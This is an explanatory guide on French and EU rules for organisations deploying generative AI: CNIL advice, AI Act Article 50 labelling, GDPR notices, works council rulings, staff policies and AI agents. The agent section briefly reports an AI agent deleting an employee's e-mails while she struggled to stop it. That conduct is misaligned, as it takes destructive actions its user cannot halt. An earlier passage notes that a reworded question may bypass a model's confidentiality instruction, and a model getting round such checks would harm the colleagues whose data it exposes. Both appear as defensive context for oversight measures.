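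### Chatbots, deepfakes and published text

The CNIL covers transparency under the AI Act in three sentences. Compared with Article 50 of the Act, two of them are much too broad:

| What the CNIL says | What Article 50 requires |
|---|---|
| Deployers must be transparent with users about their use of generative AI. | The Act has no such general duty. Deployers must give notice only in particular cases. |
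| Developers must design systems that deal directly with people so that people know they are dealing with AI. | The provider has this duty, unless the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. |
| Users of these systems must tell the public that the images, video, text and so on that they publish are AI-generated. | Deployers must label deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Other published content needs no label under this article. |

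The CNIL's summary omits two other duties. Providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, except where the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. Deployers must tell people when a system tries to recognise their emotions or sort them into categories by physical traits. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that deployers can often combine this notice with their data protection notice, and that giving notice doesn't make the use lawful. The Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in education, for example.

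A town hall that buys a ready-made chatbot for its website can expect the provider to have built in the disclosure. The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established, so the duty applies to foreign suppliers too. If the town hall commissions its own chatbot and launches it under its own name, it may be the provider and have to make the disclosure itself. Either way, it should check that the message appears, because residents will blame the town hall if it is missing.

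A deepfake is an AI-generated or altered image, audio recording or video that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic picture of the town's actual market square full of nonexistent stalls could qualify, but an obvious cartoon of the square would not. According to a Mondaq commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines, the resemblance must be noticeable but need not be exact, and people must be able to understand the label without a detection tool.

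A deployer still has to disclose a deepfake in an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in a film's credits. Published text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. This exempts a roadworks notice that a clerk reads and the council publishes as its own, but not flood updates that go from the model to the website without review. Article 50 also exempts certain uses that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

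The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, and in a voluntary code of practice dated 10 June. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the code has a section on deployers' labels and that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged the code adequate in July. Following the code will help, but according to the July amendments, such codes don't create a presumption of compliance.

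### Informing people under the GDPR

The GDPR also requires organisations to inform people about the use of their data, even when Article 50 requires no label. The CNIL's ten answers barely mention this duty. People must be able to learn who is using their data, why and on what legal basis, who receives it, how long it is kept, and how to exercise their rights or complain. An organisation must provide this information when it collects data directly from someone, or generally within a month if it obtains the data elsewhere.

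An organisation that starts using a chatbot does not always need a new privacy notice. For example, if a lettings agency's notice already covers correspondence with tenants and the use of IT suppliers, it may also cover drafting the same letters with a hosted model. Training a model on the letters is a new purpose, and the agency would have to tell tenants beforehand. If software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the organisation must also give meaningful information about how the software makes that decision.

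A council could display this notice before a resident's first message to its chatbot:

> **You are chatting with an AI system, not a member of staff.** It can make mistakes. To speak to someone, call the town hall on [number].
>
> Please do not enter health or bank details. The council uses your messages to answer your questions as part of its public service and deletes them after 30 days. [Company] hosts the chatbot for the council. You can ask for a copy of your messages or object to their use. [Link to the full privacy notice and the DPO's contact details]

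The words in bold are the disclosure that the AI Act requires. The second paragraph gives some of the information required by the GDPR, and the full notice gives the rest. The deletion period must be accurate, so the council must check its settings and the host's contract before publishing it.

For a realistic picture of a planned market square, the label can be much shorter:

> **AI-generated image.** This is how the market square could look after the works in 2027.

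The label should be visible next to the picture the first time people see it, including on social media, and a screen reader should be able to read it. If the picture shows a recognisable resident, using that person's likeness still requires a legal basis, even with the label.

### What applies in December 2026, and who enforces it

The July amendments, known as the "digital omnibus on AI", postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left deployers' duties under Article 50 in place. The dates that matter most to a deployer are now:

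| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Original list of banned uses (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Chatbot disclosure, deepfake and text labels (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, a duty of providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on using AI to make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
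| High-risk uses such as recruitment and access to essential benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already in use before the rules start to apply to them are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

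The CNIL's answer on the AI Act doesn't mention Article 4. That article originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any individual's level. A deployer that does nothing to train its staff would still be in breach.

The European Union also gave deployers limited permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may use it only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. Deployers can often avoid needing such data by comparing results for the same file under different names, as in the earlier test.

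The GDPR may change separately. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, noted in mid-June that the EU had agreed on the AI proposal but was still negotiating a second one, the "Digital Omnibus".

France has been slow to decide who will enforce the AI Act. In September 2025, the economy ministry proposed dividing the work among seventeen existing authorities. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an early 2026 article on AI-Regulation.com, counts fifteen types of AI use for the CNIL, fourteen for the consumer protection and fraud authority (DGCCRF) and seven for the media regulator (Arcom), with many shared between them. The government then removed the appointments from the bill it sent to parliament. actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reports that the government later tabled another bill while the previous one had still not passed, and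 that some of the new bill's 52 articles cover the AI Act.

The European Commission's AI Office won't fill this gap for most deployers. It supervises some systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, along with deployers in the same corporate group. National authorities supervise other deployers, such as a town hall or an independent insurer. A breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

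The CNIL already enforces the GDPR, so it can act on personal data without waiting for the French bill. Its best-known AI penalty was a €20 million fine in 2022 against Clearview AI, which collected photographs from the internet for facial recognition and was not a deployer of generative AI. The CNIL's overall figures for 2025 don't show whether it sanctioned any deployers of generative AI.

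## Setting rules for staff and checking that they work

### What staff may enter

In question 6, the CNIL recommends an internal policy that lists authorised and forbidden uses in terms staff can understand. The policy should also cover which data they may enter. That depends on the type of data and on whether the provider may reuse it, for example to train its next model. The advice in questions 5 to 7 leads to roughly these rules:

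| Type of data | Provider may reuse it | Provider may not reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Public, such as a published by-law | Usually yes, after a check for personal data and copyright | Yes |
| Personal, such as a tenant's e-mail | Never in a consumer service; elsewhere, only categories the deployer has cleared | Yes, for approved tasks, if the hosting suits the data |
| Confidential, such as a bid for a contract | No | Only in a system approved for that kind of file |

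The answers to questions 6 and 7 don't quite agree about personal data. Under question 6, a deployer whose provider may reuse the data decides case by case whether to ban all personal data or only some categories. Under question 7, staff should never enter personal data into a consumer service. The answers are consistent if the case-by-case approach applies only to business services. Even for those services, a full ban is easier to follow, because a clerk writing a letter is unlikely to stop and work out which category a tenant's flat number belongs to.

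Staff also need examples of what counts as personal data. Deleting the name from a note about "the tenant at 12 rue des Lilas who has been behind with her rent since her operation" doesn't make it anonymous. Published documents may also contain personal data, such as residents' names in council minutes, and the CNIL warns that a provider can't always reuse freely accessible data.

### Why on-premise systems still need rules

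The CNIL considers these prohibitions unnecessary when a system runs on-premises and the provider cannot reuse the data. The CNIL is right about the provider, but colleagues may not be entitled to see the data either.

Suppose a personnel officer adds a list of planned redundancies to the document store used by the company's own chatbot. A sales representative then asks the chatbot who will manage his region next spring. The search finds the list, and the model uses it to answer. The representative learns that his manager is about to lose her job, even though the data never left the company.

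Permissions on each document prevent this only if the software checks them before it gives any passages to the model. Instructing the model not to reveal confidential information is a much weaker protection, since a reworded question may bypass the instruction. Access rights in the search index can also be out of date. If the sales representative worked in the personnel office until last month, the index may still let him read that office's files.

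On-premise systems therefore also need a rule that staff may add a document to a store only if all of the store's users are entitled to read it. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle also applies to personal data on a company's own server.

### Training and input templates

The CNIL says the organisation will generally be legally liable if its staff misuse AI. The regulator wants end-users to be accountable for checking their inputs and the system's outputs, but an employer can't pass its own liability to them by making them sign a charter. The CNIL suggests compulsory training before anyone gets access, covering how the system produces its outputs, where the data may go and which uses are allowed. This training would also help a deployer meet the AI Act's literacy duty.

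The public broadcaster France Télévisions required staff to take a course before getting access to its generative AI platform and planned a dedicated helpline, according to the *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2025).

The CNIL also suggests building input templates into the tool, to steer staff towards tasks that the organisation has already tested. A lettings agency could use this one:

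> Draft a polite reply to a tenant about a repair.
> Type of repair: [ ]
> What the agency has decided: [ ]
> Date of the visit: [ ]
> Write "TENANT" where the name belongs. Use only the facts above and do not promise compensation.

The template has no field for a name, address or rent account, so staff have less reason to enter them. The agency can also test the template on past repairs before releasing it, which it couldn't do with prompts employees write themselves. An employee can still type "leak above Mrs Martin's bed" in the first field, so the agency still needs the data rules.

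### Checking the outputs

The CNIL wants end-users to check outputs for accuracy, plagiarism and bias. To check accuracy, especially when an answer gives no sources, it suggests "counterfactual research", which presumably means looking for evidence that the answer is wrong. An employee at the lettings agency would check the visit date and any sum of money against the file.

If someone strongly suspects that an output copies a protected work, the CNIL advises trying to find the original. Searching the web for a distinctive sentence often reveals word-for-word copying but doesn't reliably catch a close paraphrase or a copied image.

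End-users can spot some bias by reading, such as when a job advertisement is written as if the nurse will be a woman. But they handle one file at a time, so they can't see whether a system gives one group slightly worse results on average. The deployer has to check for that itself, for instance with the changed-name test.

The CNIL also calls it good practice never to reproduce outputs unchanged, even if the system has filters. An employee could follow this literally by changing three words in a letter to a tenant without checking the rent figure. Another, who has verified the translation of a safety notice, would have to change a correct text and might introduce a mistake. A better rule is that someone competent must check every output before it is sent or published, and check more thoroughly where an error would do more harm.

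To encourage staff to think for themselves, the CNIL suggests that a system could offer at least two answers, from which the employee takes the useful parts. This can work well for a speech or a slogan, which can have several good versions. It is much less useful for facts, because both answers come from the same model, and in a RAG system often from the same passages, so they are likely to share errors. If a model gets 10% of answers wrong, both answers would be wrong 1% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but shared errors make this more common. For example, if the staff handbook is out of date, both answers will give the old figure, and the employee may trust it more because they agree. A link to the source passage would help more and take less time to read than a second answer.

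### Over-reliance and loss of skill

The CNIL uses "automation bias" to mean the loss of confidence or competence that comes from using a system too much. The term usually means accepting a machine's suggestion too readily, even when there is evidence against it, and the AI Act uses it in that sense.

The two problems need different remedies. An experienced lawyer with her skills intact may still accept a false citation on her first day with a chatbot, so she needs to open the cited judgment. A trainee who has never drafted a contract without AI needs practice doing so, because he may check every citation and still not notice a missing clause.

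The CNIL cites no experiments to show that training, edited outputs or double answers reduce either problem, but a deployer can run a small test. The lettings agency could take 40 drafts that it won't send, put one wrong date or amount into 20 of them, and ask staff to check all 40 as usual. If staff catch 14 of the 20 errors, their measured rate is 70%, though with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be about 50% to 85%. The agency can still use the result to estimate roughly how many faulty letters reach tenants. If the system makes a mistake in 5% of real drafts and staff miss 30% of those mistakes, the estimate is about 15 in every 1,000 letters. The agency could then repeat the test with sources displayed, or with two answers, and see whether staff catch more.

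### Who watches over the system

In question 8, the CNIL gives the main role to the DPO, who works with the information security officer where necessary. If a chatbot shows an employee someone else's payslip, for example, the security officer would find and fix the error in the access rights, and the DPO would advise on whether the company must report a data breach.

The DPO can also be the contact for staff with ethical concerns. If a concern is justified, the DPO should be able to warn the organisation and ask for changes, including changes that only the provider can make. However, under the GDPR, a DPO should not also decide how the organisation uses personal data, because they would then be checking their own decisions. A manager therefore has to be responsible for the system and be able to switch it off.

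For particularly sensitive uses, the CNIL recommends considering an ethics committee or a single delegated contact. Either should give a formal opinion before the launch and before any new use, then receive regular updates, for instance in an annual review. The CNIL wants people from outside the operational teams because they may notice risks that those teams overlook or play down. It doesn't say that management must follow their opinion. A hospital that wants AI to help prioritise patients has good reason to set up a committee, unlike a lettings agency that uses AI to draft repair letters.

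The CNIL also advises asking end-users regularly, in the first months and years, how useful the system is and what its shortcomings are. The survey may also include anyone else the system affects. Staff who have stopped using the tool are worth including, since they may know most about its faults. For a tool that flags missing documents in benefit applications, the council should also ask families whether they were asked for papers they had already sent.

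### Consulting the works council

The CNIL's answers don't mention that private companies with at least 50 employees must inform and consult the works council (*comité social et économique*, or CSE) before introducing new technology or making a major change to working conditions, under article L.2312-8 of the Labour Code. This requirement has halted several French projects. The works council gives an opinion and has no veto, but a court can suspend a system until the consultation is over. Town councils have staff committees under separate civil service rules.

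On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ruled against a company that had piloted AI tools before it finished consulting its works council. The company told the council about the tools in January 2024 but refused to consult it, and the council went to court in June. The company opened a consultation in September and argued that it was still only testing the tools. The court held that the pilot was already a first implementation and suspended the tools until the consultation ended, according to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, by the law firm CMS. The legal journal *Semaine sociale Lamy* (2025) reports that all the employees concerned were using the tools at least in part. The court also awarded the works council €5,000 in provisional damages.

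The France Télévisions ruling matters most to a deployer that follows the CNIL's advice. The broadcaster had noticed more and more connections from work computers to outside AI services, so it built a secure platform, which about 800 employees had used since spring 2024. It argued that the platform only made existing tools safer and that nobody had to use it, but the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris ordered a consultation and suspended the rollout. The court counted the compulsory training against the company, reasoning that it would lead more staff to use the technology and so increase its effects.

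In the same ruling, the judge did not require the broadcaster to consult its works council on a new version of its personnel chatbot, although the chatbot now ran on a large language model. The council had already given its opinion on the first version and had not shown that the new version would affect staff in new ways.

The *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026) required consultation even though the software being replaced already used AI. The new tools would cover all employees instead of two business units, and managers would use the data in annual reviews. But on 10 February 2026, the Paris court found that a four-month voluntary trial of Microsoft's Copilot needed no consultation. The employer had not yet decided to deploy it, and the works council had identified no specific effect on jobs or health, according to CMS's *Copilot 365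 n’est pas un projet important*.

A second commentary, CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA*, concludes that a tool's effects on work matter more than its technical novelty. These cases fit that conclusion, but they are all first-instance rulings, and a higher court could disagree. For now, a short trial with a few volunteers is fairly safe, but giving a tool to everyone is risky even if the employer calls it a pilot.

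An employer may also have to consult the works council about the rules themselves. The CFDT union's guide *Tableau de bord des leviers réglementaires et des outils juridiques* says that it must do so when it updates its internal rules or IT charter. The Labour Code also requires consultation on any means of monitoring employees' activity. That could include the "regular checks" that the CNIL recommends, if they involve reading logs or scoring individuals on whether they spot planted errors. An employer who proposes the tool, the charter and the checks together can cover all three in one consultation. Deliberately obstructing the council can lead to a fine of €7,500, according to the union federation Solidaires.

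### What organisations have done so far

The best figures on practice come from an online survey of 2,390 DPOs that Afpa, the national adult training agency, ran between 5 and 21 November 2025. The CNIL published the results as *Les DPO à l’heure de l’IA*. Most of them cover only the 70% of surveyed organisations that use AI or plan to.

| Result | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI now | 46%, and another 24% plan to | All organisations |
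| Use or plan generative AI | 81% | Organisations using or planning AI |
| Bought from outside suppliers | 73% | AI systems in those organisations |
| Have run awareness activities or issued a staff charter | 32%, and another 48% plan to | Organisations using or planning AI |
| Have a formal AI strategy or policy | 19%, and another 46% are preparing one | Organisations using or planning AI |
| Have an ethics committee or similar body | 20% | Organisations using or planning AI |
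| Involve the DPO in AI projects always or often | 58% | DPOs in those organisations |
| Lack clear documentation on AI systems | 44% | DPOs in those organisations |

The 81% is probably the share of organisations that use or plan to use generative AI. The CNIL describes it on its page of key figures as a share of systems, but the chart's categories add up to far more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose several.

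The 32% figure counts organisations that have run awareness activities or adopted a charter, so fewer may have written rules. These organisations are about 22% of everyone surveyed. About a third of the organisations used to calculate the 32% are still only planning to use AI, so some of those without a charter may not need one yet. Larger organisations are more likely to have taken at least one of these steps, with 44% of the biggest having done so compared with 16% of the smallest.

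The results also suggest that the CNIL expects a lot of DPOs. Among those employed in-house or shared between organisations, 60% spend at most a quarter of their working time on the role. Of all respondents, 85% had received no specific training in AI. Where an ethics committee exists, only 66% of DPOs regularly take part in it.

The CNIL calls the survey representative and gives a margin of error of 2%. That margin allows for chance in a random sample, but these respondents were the roughly 6% of the 38,000 DPOs contacted who chose to answer. DPOs who deal with AI may have been more likely to reply. Every organisation in the survey also has a DPO, so the average French employer has probably done less. The results also don't show whether the July 2024 advice had any effect, since the CNIL did not compare organisations that followed it with others.

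### When the system acts on its own

The CNIL wrote its advice for systems that produce something for a person to read. AI agents can also carry out tasks, such as searching a mailbox, booking a meeting or making a payment. In July 2026, France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum) examined agents in a note produced with the CNIL, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. The note treats the 2024 answers as a first set of good practices for agents, but several of those answers no longer work as written.

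The rules on entering data are the first to fall short when staff use AI agents. A clerk may type only "prepare tomorrow's meeting", but an agent with access to her e-mail, calendar and shared folders may read far more than the task requires and pass some of it to outside services. Telling her what not to type doesn't prevent this, so the deployer has to limit what the agent can open.

An agent may also keep information from one task to the next. The council gives the example of someone who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent but can't be sure that every copy in the agent's memory is gone. It suggests giving each agent a separate memory for each purpose, with data that expire automatically.

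Checking an agent's final output is no longer enough either, because an early error can affect everything that follows. An agent that takes 20 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of error, has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake. Some mistakes also cause harm before anyone reads the result. The note mentions an employee of a large technology company whose agent deleted many of her work e-mails while she struggled to stop it remotely.

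Someone asked to approve all 20 steps would probably click automatically. The council instead proposes sorting actions by risk and requiring human approval for the critical ones, along with a stop button and a record of the data, agents and outside services involved in each task. For decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, it points out that approval counts as human involvement under the GDPR only if the person has a real influence on the outcome.

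A town hall could apply this to an assistant for its reception desk. The assistant might read the public calendar and draft replies freely, but a clerk would have to see the recipient, text and any attachments of each e-mail to a resident before approving it. The assistant would not be able to access benefit files or delete anything.
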